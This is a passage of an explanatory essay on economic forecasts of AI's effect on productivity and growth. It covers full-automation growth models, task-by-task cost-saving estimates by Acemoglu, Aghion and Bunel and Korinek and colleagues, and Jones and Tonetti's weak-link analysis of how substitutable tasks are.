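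The weakest assumption is the size of the upstream advantage. TFP in the American software industries grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster than in business as a whole from 2012 to 2017, and 4.7 points faster from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the whole 2.6-point increase to generative AI, starting in 2017 because researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models that year. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so few firms were using generative AI for most of the period. Their finding that software of all kinds contributed half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 is likewise weak evidence of how much AI alone contributed.

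They also apply the advantage to all intangibles, although the software industries make up only about 6% of American business output. If AI gave a 2.5-point advantage to software alone, the formula would give 0.4 points of extra labour productivity growth, including 0.15 points of TFP growth. To support the wider assumption, they point out that the price of intangibles fell by 2.5% a year relative to other business output between 2019 and 2022. This price decline is evidence that productivity grew faster in intangibles, but not that AI caused it.

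The estimate could be too low because it leaves out spillovers, the gains to firms that copy or build on knowledge they did not pay for, which would also raise TFP downstream. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that spillovers may have weakened as large companies have become better at keeping their software and data to themselves.

### Growth from machines that build machines

In the framework of Bontadini and colleagues, people still do most of the work. The limiting case is an economy in which machines can do all production work, including building more machines. Labour no longer limits output, and the production function becomes:

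Y = A · K

If A is 0.3, 100 units of capital produce 30 units of output a year. If people save 30% of output, they add 9 units of new capital, while 5% of the existing capital, or 5 units, wears out. The capital stock grows from 100 to 104, and output also grows by 4%. The same calculation applies whatever the size of the capital stock, so output grows by 4% a year for ever. The growth rate is s · A − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

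TFP does not grow in this economy. Capital earns all the income, so its factor share is one and the residual is 4 − 1 × 4 = 0. Output keeps growing because each new machine adds as much as the one before, whereas with human workers diminishing returns would eventually end this growth.

If a single improvement doubles A to 0.6, the 100 units of capital produce 60 units of output, of which people save 18. After subtracting the 5 units that wear out, the capital stock grows by 13%. Output doubles at once and then grows by 13% a year instead of 4%, so each further doubling takes under six years instead of about eighteen. TFP doubles in the year of the improvement and doesn't grow after that.

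Output can therefore grow fast without fast TFP growth, and a single rise in TFP can permanently change output's growth rate. A forecast of a one-time gain in TFP implies a one-time gain in output only if labour remains essential.

If A keeps rising, even slowly, growth accelerates. Suppose A grows by 1% a year, slightly less than the American average since World War II. Output growth starts at about 5%, reaches 14% after seventy years, and keeps rising without limit. Growth is explosive even though TFP growth stays at 1%. If statisticians left the machines out of measured inputs, they would report TFP growth of 4% a year even with A constant at 0.3.

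### The conditions for rapid growth

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review growth models of this kind. They conclude that automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Their simplest example keeps human workers in the production function:

Y = A · K + B · L

One machine produces A units of output and one worker produces B, each without the other. As machines accumulate, they come to produce almost all output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If A and B are constant, the wage stays at B and the return on a machine stays at A. Since neither rises, the price-based formula for the residual also gives TFP growth of zero, however fast output grows.

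The result depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose there are 100 workers and 100 machines, which together produce 100 units of output, and the number of machines then rises to 10,000. With an elasticity of 2, one standard formula is:

Y = (½√K + ½√L)²

Output rises to 3,025. With an elasticity of 0.5, the corresponding formula is:

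Y = 2KL / (K + L)

Output rises only to 198, and no number of machines could bring it to 200. Trammell and Korinek's result requires an elasticity of substitution above one, so that machines can drive growth on their own, but it does not require perfect substitution. With imperfect substitution, people still do some things that machines do less well, and wages rise quickly as machines become plentiful.

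Most estimates put today's elasticity at one or below, so the result describes what would happen if AI raised it above one, not the present economy. For output to grow at all, the machines must also produce enough to outpace their own wear, which in the earlier example requires A to exceed 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17.

Full automation could also arrive without a sudden advance in AI. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that already knows how to build a robot worker, but at a high price. At first nobody builds one because people are cheaper. Ordinary productivity growth then raises wages and capital per worker, while the price of the robot stays the same. If capital's share is 0.35, robots become profitable once capital per worker exceeds about 54% of the price of a robot that can replace one worker, or $540,000 for a robot that costs $1 million. Above that threshold, a shortage of labour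 no longer limits what additional capital can produce, and growth rises sharply.

Consumption can grow rapidly even if people remain essential in making consumer goods, provided that machines can build machines without human labour. If capital grows by 13% a year and its share in the production of consumer goods stays at 0.35, consumption grows by 0.35 × 13, or about 4.6% a year, and labour keeps its share of income in that sector. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour to be exactly one in the production of consumer goods.

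Natural resources are a more serious limit. If production also needs land or minerals in fixed supply, adding machines again brings diminishing returns, and growth eventually stops unless TFP rises. When resources receive a constant share of income, long-run growth in a fully automated economy is:

growth of output = growth of TFP / resource share

Trammell and Korinek put the resource share at 5% or less. At a 5% share, TFP growth of 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year. In an economy that also depends on a fixed number of workers, with capital's share at 33%, the same TFP growth supports output growth of only 1.5% a year.

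Growth would take a long time to approach that 20%. With the saving and depreciation rates used above, and 30 units of output from the first 100 units of capital, growth begins at just under 5% a year and takes about seventy years to reach 10%. A large one-time rise in TFP would shorten this time, because capital would accumulate faster from the start.

A constant resource share is an assumption. If other inputs cannot easily replace resources, the resource share rises as machines multiply, and resources become almost the only limit on output. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon, because the resource share is not noticeably rising and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But they also cite evidence that other inputs substitute poorly for energy in the short run, though better over longer periods.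 This suggests that the resource share has stayed low only because people have kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. An economy growing by 10% or 20% a year would need those improvements to come much faster.

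## Adding up cost savings task by task

Most forecasts for the next decade assume that AI will speed up or take over some tasks, such as checking contracts or answering customers, and leave the rest to people. Forecasters estimate how much AI will cut the cost of each task, then add up the savings to get the rise in TFP. Economists using essentially the same formula have estimated gains from under 1% over ten years to more than 13% by 2030.

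### Hulten's theorem

The formula is a version of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

ΔA/A ≈ Σ ωᵢ · cᵢ

Here ωᵢ is the share of the economy's total spending that goes to task i, and cᵢ is the proportional fall in the cost of doing that task once, holding wages and returns to capital fixed. Σ means the sum over all tasks. If contract review makes up 2% of spending and AI cuts its cost by 10%, TFP rises by 0.2%.

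The formula applies whether law firms respond by reviewing more contracts or by employing fewer lawyers, who then find other work. In an efficient economy, the response hardly affects total output, because workers and machines already produce the same value at the margin in every use. The cheaper reviews free 0.2% of the economy's resources, which add about 0.2% to output wherever they are used.

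This reasoning requires small changes and an efficient economy, in which a task's share of spending reflects what it contributes to output. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, call the theorem a first-order approximation, meaning it ignores how spending shares change as some tasks become much cheaper than others.

For AI, forecasters usually reduce the sum to four numbers:

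TFP gain ≈ exposure × adoption × labour cost saving × labour share

Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could help with, weighted by their value. Adoption is the fraction of those tasks for which firms actually use AI. The calculation includes the labour share because experiments measure savings in working time, and labour is only part of a task's cost.

### Two estimates, ten times apart

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*:

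0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP rises by 0.66% over ten years, or a little under 0.07 percentage points a year. The exposure figure of 20% is from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether language models could greatly shorten each task. The adoption figure of 23% is from a computer vision study led by Maja Svanberg, which found that AI would pay for itself at current costs in only that fraction of vision tasks. The 27% saving is the average from two experiments, one on professionals writing with ChatGPT (40%) and one on customer service agents (14%). Labour's share of costs in the exposed work is 53.5%. A 2024 draft used 57%, which gives a TFP gain of 0.71%.

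Acemoglu suspects that even this estimate is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and AI may have no objective measure of success to learn from. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) gives the adjusted estimate as less than 0.53%.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

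0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The annual figure is easily confused with Acemoglu's 0.71%, which covers a whole decade. The economics blog Marginal Revolution stressed the distinction between the decade total and the annual rate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and called 0.71 points a year plausible.

Aghion and Bunel object to the 23% adoption figure because it holds the cost of AI constant for a decade and comes from computer vision, where they think progress has been slower than in some other fields. Svanberg's own projections imply that AI will pay for itself in about 50% of tasks after ten years if computing costs fall by 22% a year, as one estimate of recent trends suggests, and in 80% if they fall by 50% a year. To estimate the cost saving, Aghion and Bunel also include an experiment in which programmers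 finished a coding task in 56% less time. Acemoglu had left it out because the task was too narrow.

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Aghion and Bunel's inputs with Acemoglu's. They put exposure at 3.0 times his figure, adoption at 2.2 times, cost saving at 1.5 times and labour share at 1.07 times. These ratios multiply to give the tenfold gap between the two estimates. On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for 47% of the gap and adoption for 33%. The cost saving from finishing tasks faster, the subject of most experiments, accounts for only 17%.

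Exposure is also the input with the weakest evidence. Studies that examine jobs task by task find about 20%. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities each job requires, and a job can depend heavily on an ability such as reading even if AI speeds up few of its tasks. Aghion and Bunel note that the 60% is not a share of GDP, but they assume the GDP share is similar. Their case is stronger on adoption, since there is little reason to expect the cost of AI to stay fixed for ten years. The formula gives 2.3% over the decade with Acemoglu's exposure figure and Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs.

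They also made an estimate without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year in Europe during the electrification of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. These figures are for labour productivity. On that measure, their task-based estimate comes to about 1 point a year once capital has adjusted to the higher TFP. The two methods agree only if AI proves as important as electricity or computers, which is disputed.

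Several institutions have since reused the formula, some with a shared input, so their forecasts are not fully independent. Cunningham's survey lists the 23% figure from computer vision as a key input to both an International Monetary Fund study of Europe (about 1% over five years) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model (1.5% by 2035). Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead built up estimates by industry, including the benefits to firms that buy from more productive suppliers. Their *Miracle or Myth* put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, used projections for 65 industries and raised the upper end to 0.9 points for the United States.

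### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the formula to compare three scenarios rather than to make a forecast, and they attach no probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the AI model Claude, published the paper.

They count individual instances of tasks, such as the review of one contract, and assume that AI affects only cognitive work, which employs 62% of American workers. Exposure then means the share of all work, weighted by pay, that AI can affect, and adoption means the share of instances in which people use AI. They measure savings in logarithms, so a saving of 0.80 means the same resources produce e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as much.

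| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of work done with AI | 4.6% | 30% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving on that work | 27% | 40% | 0.30 (log) | 0.45 (log) | 0.80 (log) |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
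| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 2024 to 2030 | 2024 to 2030 | 2024 to 2030 |

The third row multiplies exposure by adoption to give the amount of AI use. The modest scenario has about as much AI use as Acemoglu's forecast. The extreme scenario has the same amount as Aghion and Bunel's baseline, but it reaches that level in little more than half the time, and AI saves much more on each piece of work.

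All three scenarios start from data for 2025 and 2026. Exposure is 14%, based on the tasks for which people already use Claude at work. Korinek and colleagues set adoption at 10%, below the 18% of firms that used AI in a Census Bureau survey from late 2025, because those firms use it for few tasks and only some of the time. By these figures, AI now does 1.4% of the economy's work. With a cost saving of 0.35, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 0.3% so far.

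The values for 2030 are assumptions. Exposure of 20% to 50% spans the range of feasibility ratings in Eloundou's study, so Acemoglu's 20% is at the low end of what that study supports. The assumptions about adoption have a weaker basis. Adoption has to double from its 2026 level in the modest scenario and rise sixfold in the extreme one, and Korinek and colleagues point out that earlier technologies spread much more slowly than AI chatbots have so far.

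The MIT Stone Center calculates that the extreme scenario adds an average of 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the six years, but growth accelerates sharply during that period. In the last twelve months, TFP grows by 7.3% in the extreme scenario, 2.3% in the substantial one and 1.2% in the modest one, compared with 1% without AI. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so data from 2026 cannot show which one is closest to reality.

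### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4% higher in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while TFP is only 13.4% higher. Most of the difference comes from the capital stock, which is 56.3% larger. Capital's share of income averages about 47% over the period, so the extra capital multiplies output by 1.563^0.47, or about 1.24. Higher unemployment multiplies output by about 0.95. Combined with the TFP gain, these effects give 1.134 × 1.24 × 0.95, or about 1.34, close to the model's 1.324.

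Capital grows for two reasons. First, as with any rise in TFP, the return on capital goes up, here from 6.5% to 8.3% a year, which draws in more investment. The second reason is specific to automation, which moves work from people to computers, so the economy needs more computers. With 90% of the AI work automated, GDP rises by 43%. If AI only assisted workers, the model's equations would give a gain of about 23% for the same cost savings, even if investors supplied unlimited capital at the old return.

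Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. If it rises by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario increases by 21% instead of 32%. Varying this assumption, which is unrelated to what AI can do, changes the forecast GDP gain from 21% to 43% but leaves the TFP gain almost unchanged.

Their value is half of a published long-run estimate, but it still implies more investment than five years of saving at historical rates would finance. They defend it by arguing that automated work mostly needs computing equipment, which companies can build in a year or two with funding from around the world.

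### How wages and capital divide the gain

Korinek and colleagues distinguish automation, in which AI does the work itself, from augmentation, in which it makes a worker more productive. Suppose a contract review costs $100 in wages and AI brings the cost down to $64. With augmentation, the $64 goes to a lawyer who does the review in less time, while with automation it pays for computing equipment. The economy saves $36 either way, so the rise in TFP is the same in both cases.

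Spending on labour for this review falls by $36 under augmentation and by the whole $100 under automation. Under augmentation, some of that spending returns because clients order more reviews when they are cheaper. Whether the lower demand for labour reduces wages depends on capital. By the price-based formula for the residual, the gain has to appear in wages or in what capital earns.

In the substantial scenario, the first-order TFP gain is 3.2%. If the rental price of capital stayed the same, all of the gain would go to wages, which would rise by the gain divided by labour's share, 0.032/0.6, or roughly 5.5%. But automation increases the demand for capital, which raises its rental price by 4.6%, so wages rise by only 1.9% (2.1% once the model includes unemployment). If capital responds more weakly, as in the 1% assumption above, the average wage falls by 1.6%. In the extreme scenario it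 falls by 9.2%.

Wages are most at risk when AI takes over a lot of work but reduces its cost only slightly. A large amount of income then shifts from workers to capital, with little gain to offset the loss. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". But the average wage cannot fall if capital is plentiful enough to keep its rental price constant.

Even with the baseline response of capital, labour's total income in the extreme scenario is only 0.5% higher than without AI, while capital's is 81% higher. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 33.6% higher in all others, because the output of workers such as plumbers and nurses' aides becomes scarce relative to everything else. A TFP forecast doesn't show how income is divided. Much of the division depends on the share of automation, which ranges from 50% to 90% across the scenarios. About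 half of conversations in Claude's chat application already look like automation, as does about three quarters of its use through other software.

### Testing the inputs and premises

Most of the evidence on cost savings is old. In the *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief list seven studies of work with AI, all using data from 2023 or earlier. The customer service study uses data from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The average improvement across the seven studies is 37%, or 31% without the studies of programming. Filippucci, Gal and Schief use 30% in their forecast.

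They also found that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, had averaged time savings with increases in output as if they were the same thing. They are different, since a worker who needs 40% less time for a task can do 67% more of it. Converting everything to output raises the average of the seven studies from 37% to 57%. The correct conversion for the formula depends on what firms do when a task gets cheaper. If they keep buying the same quantity, the percentage fall in cost is the right measure, and Acemoglu's 27% barely changes. If they keep spending the same amount, the right measure is the fall in the logarithm of cost, and Acemoglu's TFP gain rises from 0.66% to 0.79%. Either way, the error is small compared with the disagreement about exposure.

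Newer evidence comes from records of actual use. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post on the disagreement, reports that Anthropic's Economic Index used data from Claude to estimate a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 points of productivity growth a year, within the same framework as Acemoglu's. Such estimates are probably too high, because people bring AI the jobs it is good at and chat logs don't record the time they later spend checking the answers. Korinek and colleagues are also cautious about these data. Conversations with Claude imply an average saving of 1.6 in logarithms (a fivefold increase in productivity), and their scenarios start at about a quarter of that saving. The modest scenario keeps the saving at 0.30 until 2030, as if models stopped improving, and even the extreme one reaches half of the figure from conversations.

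A more basic problem is that the formula leaves out new products. It weights each saving by existing spending, so a product that nobody could buy before has a weight of zero, however valuable it turns out to be. The Penn Wharton forecast explicitly excludes new products and improvements in quality. Korinek and colleagues do include new tasks, up to one for every two that AI automates, but only as a source of work for people, and by construction these tasks add nothing to TFP. Leaving out new products makes the estimates too low if those products are useful. Acemoglu points out that some may have negative social value, in which case output could rise by more than people's welfare.

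Acemoglu's calculation and Aghion and Bunel's also leave out faster research, and Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound for that reason. Korinek and colleagues include faster research, but in their model it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030.

The estimates assume an efficient economy, in which people displaced by AI move straight to other work of equal value. This assumption tends to make the estimates too high. In the extreme scenario, many displaced people cannot make that move, and unemployment reaches 11.9%. If wages adjusted instantly, unemployment would be 3.1% and GDP would be 36.6% higher than without AI, instead of 32.4%, so slow adjustment reduces the gain by about four percentage points. Market power could reduce it by more. Aghion and Bunel believe that the computer boom faded partly because a few technology companies grew large enough to discourage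 new competitors. The same companies already dominate the supply of data and computing power for AI, so Aghion and Bunel recommend stronger competition policy.

Adding up cost savings also assumes that changes are small. Baqaee and Farhi show that this assumption can fail badly when an input is hard to replace. Oil made up a small part of world spending in the 1970s, so the first-order formula gives it little weight, but accounting for how hard it was to replace almost triples the estimated damage from the oil shocks. The approximation can also overstate progress. Spending shifts over time towards industries where productivity grows slowly, and Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this reduced cumulative American TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

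Korinek and colleagues therefore solve their model exactly, assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another. As AI makes a task cheaper, its share of spending falls, so further savings on it matter less. The correction is tiny in the modest scenario and small in the substantial one, where the log production gain falls from 0.032 to 0.029. In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13.4% in the exact solution, compared with 15.5% under the simple formula. Errors of this size are too small to explain a tenfold disagreement, but they grow quickly when AI makes a task almost free.

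## Limits set by the tasks that stay scarce

If AI made contract review free, people would have every contract checked. Output would rise, but only by a limited amount, because a contract to build a house is of little use without builders. Building would be a weak link, meaning an essential task that stays scarce while others become plentiful.

The economist Michael Kremer built a model of economic development on this idea in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle exploded after a rubber seal called an O-ring turned brittle in the cold and leaked. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Timothy Taylor compares the economy to a car. Some of its parts could handle 300 miles an hour, but its top speed is limited by the parts that couldn't.

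Computing is a precedent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### What a free task is worth

To put a number on this, divide all tasks into two groups. AI will make the first group free and leave the second unchanged. With an elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, output is:

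Y^(−m) = a₁ · Y₁^(−m) + a₂ · Y₂^(−m), where m = (1 − σ)/σ

Y₁ and Y₂ are the quantities of work done in each group, and a₁ and a₂ are constant weights. When σ is below one, m is positive. In a competitive economy, each group's share of spending equals its term on the right divided by Y^(−m). So if the first group's share is s, the second term is (1 − s) · Y^(−m).

Now let Y₁ grow without limit. Its term shrinks to zero, the second term stays the same, and the new level of output, Y′, satisfies Y′^(−m) = (1 − s) · Y^(−m). Solving for the gain gives:

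Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this formula to software and cognitive work in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. They assume cognitive work earns half of all labour income, or a third of total income.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from free software (s = 2%) | Gain from free cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
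| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.3, an unlimited supply of cognitive work would make the country only 19% richer. At σ = 1, enough of any one task can make up for a shortage of all the others. The range of outcomes in the table could cover the whole disagreement about AI and growth.

Hours and the capital stock don't change in this calculation, so the entire 19% gain is TFP. The gain happens only once. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

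If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, making 95% of the economy's work free multiplies output by 3.6, and making 99% free multiplies it by 7.2. Jones therefore expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Weak links also make losses larger than gains. With the same σ, halving the amount of software would reduce output by 3.3%, while an infinite amount would raise it by only 0.9%. Jones worries that misuse of AI could cause such losses, since someone who used it to hack the financial system could do far more economic damage than the size of that system suggests.

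The formula leaves out a large benefit because it holds the output of the second group constant, as if the people and machines that used to do the free tasks now did nothing. By Hulten's theorem, the resources released by making software free are worth about 2% of output, so the full gain at σ = 0.3 is closer to 2.9% than 0.9%. The correction is larger for cognitive work. If everyone whose work became free moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48% instead of 19%, and at σ = 0.5 it would double.

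An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the lower figures may describe the first few years better. But free cognitive work could add more than those figures. In the 95% case, moving every person and machine to the remaining 5% of the work would multiply output by 72 instead of 3.6, provided they were all suited to it. The simple formula leaves out this movement, though Jones and Tonetti allow people to move in their full growth model. The formula also leaves out extra investment and any effect of AI on research.

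### Splitting past TFP growth between people and machines

Jones and Tonetti also use this production function to study the past. In their model, either people or machines can do a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Let k be the yearly growth in machines' productivity at the tasks they do, p the growth in people's productivity at theirs, and z the growth from everything else, such as better products or a better allocation of resources. With α as capital's share of income:

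TFP growth = z + α · k + (1 − α) · p = (z + p) + α · (k − p)

Switching a task from people to machines does not appear in this equation, because the switch itself adds nothing. A bank that pays its staff $100 to process a batch of cheques would buy a machine when the machine's cost per batch fell to $100, and on that day it would save nothing. If the machine's cost kept falling by 3.6% a year and the staff's cost would have stayed at $100, the bank would save about $30 a batch after ten years. Automation saves money because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

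The result depends on machines improving smoothly. If a new machine instead cuts the cost of a task from $100 to $64 at once, the bank saves $36 on the first day. Forecasts that add up cost savings task by task assume such jumps, so they don't contradict Jones and Tonetti.

Jones and Tonetti use Bureau of Labor Statistics data on American private business from 1950 to 2023. On their measure, TFP grew by 1.2% a year over that period. They use Department of Agriculture data for farming from 1950 to 2021 and official industry accounts for four other industries from 1987 to 2017.

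None of these sources records which tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources. It first listed at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, including only tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

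To work out k and p, Jones and Tonetti start by splitting American TFP growth into changes in the effectiveness of each input. Labour's effectiveness rises 2.3% a year, while capital's falls 1.0%. Capital's falls even though machines have clearly not been getting worse, because automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks, leaving less for each. Automation also concentrates workers on fewer tasks, so more people work on each weak link.

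This concentration makes labour more effective even if nobody gets better at any task. Jones and Tonetti calculate its contribution as the automation rate divided by 1 − σ. With σ = 0.3, that is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 points a year, slightly more than the total 2.3% gain in labour's effectiveness. So z + p, the contribution of better workers and everything else, is about −0.1%. The other 1.3 points of TFP growth must come from α · (k − p). Dividing the unrounded figure by a capital share of 0.35 gives machines a lead of 3.6 points a year.

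Jones and Tonetti treat 3.6 as a minimum because they assume that the tasks machines take over use at least as much labour, on average, as the human tasks that remain. If the automated tasks use more, concentration explains more of labour's gain and machines must have improved even faster. They justify the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines. Tasks that people do slowly take a lot of labour, so machines should tend to take them over first.

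If machines had kept improving at the same pace, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023. The actual share that year was 42%. Further improvements would have hardly mattered, and TFP growth would have been about one percentage point a year lower, a reduction of 87%.

| Sector | Period | TFP growth, % a year | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost without further automation |
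|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software and publishing | 1987–2017 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 50% |

The losses in the last four rows are smaller partly because those periods are shorter, so capital's share has less time to fall. Farming loses little over seventy years because capital already had a large share of farm income and would have kept 13% of it.

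If these estimates are right, they explain part of the residual. Jones and Tonetti attribute nearly all of the 1.2% a year to machines that improved quickly and did a growing share of the work. This explanation is much more specific than "technology", and it shows why better machines alone were not enough.

But the machines' improvement is calculated as a remainder, and the method doesn't show what caused it. It also can't separate z from p. The total of −0.1% could mean that neither changed, or that people improved while the allocation of resources got worse. Official statistics have already removed the effect of education, so a low p doesn't mean that schooling was useless. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today, without a computer, would probably be little better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

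### Evidence that tasks are poor substitutes

The future gains and the historical results both depend on σ, which Jones and Tonetti infer from other researchers' studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues reviewed these studies and put the average at 0.3. Alwyn Young found 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.5 to 0.7.

According to Jones and Tonetti, σ must be lower than these estimates. When wages rise, firms can get more from machines at the tasks machines already do, and they can also give machines new tasks. Studies of capital and labour measure both responses, while σ describes only the first. The estimates are therefore a loose upper limit on σ. With a limit of 0.3, the formula gives a gain from free cognitive work of at most 19%, and with a limit of 0.7, at most 158%.

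These studies also measure something broader than how well plentiful cognitive work can replace scarce physical work, which is what matters for AI. A single σ treats every pair of tasks as equally substitutable, even though a video call can often replace a business trip and legal advice cannot replace a roof.

More direct evidence comes from the share of income that goes to computers. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and σ determines whether their total spending on it rises or falls. If the price of computing halves relative to everything else, spending on computing relative to other spending rises by 41% when σ is 1.5, stays the same when σ is 1, and falls by 29% when σ is 0.5.

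In American private business, computers' share of income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously and computers are used almost everywhere. New uses should have pushed the share up, so its fall is good evidence that σ is below one.

This is weaker evidence that σ is as low as 0.3. If the price of computing had fallen tenfold since 2000, a σ of 0.3 would have cut relative spending on it by 80%, but that spending actually fell by about 31%. Either new uses of computing made up most of the difference, or σ is higher. With no new uses, σ would be about 0.84, and free cognitive work would then multiply output by more than eight. People have found new uses for computers, so σ is presumably between 0.3 and 0.84. The income figures were published in 2024, so they miss the latest spending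 on AI data centres.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, discuss what can be learned about AI from such income shares. Cloud computing is one complication, because income from rented servers is counted in the provider's industry. Industry figures can therefore make it seem that AI has hardly spread beyond technology companies. The national total is less affected because it still includes servers located in the country.

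Slow reorganisation is a more serious problem. Firms often have to redesign jobs and procedures before AI is much use to them. While they do so, they may respond weakly to falling AI prices, and economists could mistake the delay for a permanently low σ. Bontadini and colleagues find that their estimates are consistent with either weak links or too little investment in reorganisation. The distinction matters because reorganisation eventually ends, whereas a low σ would keep limiting output for as long as some tasks stayed scarce.

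### Testing the historical result

The choice of σ also has a large effect on the historical estimates. With σ = 0.1, machines improved at least 2.2 percentage points a year faster than people, and freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 57% of TFP growth. With σ = 0.5, the gap is 6.2 points and the freeze would have removed 134% of TFP growth, meaning that TFP would have fallen.

The last result is hard to believe because it implies that people's skills and all other sources of productivity together declined by at least 0.9% a year for seven decades. This suggests that σ is below 0.5 or that automation was slower than ChatGPT estimated. Jones and Tonetti nevertheless used 0.5 as their main assumption in January 2026, in slides also titled *Past Automation and Future AI*. By March they had lowered it to 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique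 from July, gives the value as 0.2. On the same data, the loss from freezing automation would then be between 57% and 87%.

A figure in Taylor's summary of Jones's latest article also fits σ = 0.2. In that calculation, making cognitive labour free adds 19% to GDP, the same as in the earlier one, but cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs instead of a third. With σ = 0.3, GDP would rise by 35%.

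The estimated pace of automation matters even more. If machines took over human tasks at half the rate estimated using ChatGPT, their estimated lead over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In software, it would become negative, at −1.0. These are minimum estimates, so machines may still have improved faster than people, but the data would no longer show it.

The rate would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%, with the 1950 figure unchanged. Experts could easily disagree by that much about what counts as automated, for example over whether a supermarket checkout is automated when the customer scans the goods. The measured share of automated tasks also depends on how finely the list divides up the work, because every task on it has equal weight. Listing "care for patients" as ten tasks instead of one would change that share even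 if the work in hospitals stayed the same.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. Repetition would reveal random errors, but not a bias that appears every time. For example, a language model may find plenty of sources about jobs that machines took over but few about jobs that people kept doing. Having historians rate a sample of the same tasks would be a better check.

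The frozen economy is also an artificial comparison, because Jones and Tonetti assume that machines would have improved just as fast if nobody had been able to use them for new tasks. Companies develop better machines partly to automate more tasks, and without that prospect they might have redirected their research or done less of it. The 87% is best read as a measure of how much growth relied on machines doing new work, rather than a prediction of how much growth a ban on automation would have prevented.

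The result least affected by measurement is that switching a task to a new method when both methods cost the same adds nothing by itself, because this follows from firms choosing the cheaper method. It is plausible that machines drove most TFP growth, but that finding depends on a single uncertain set of ratings.

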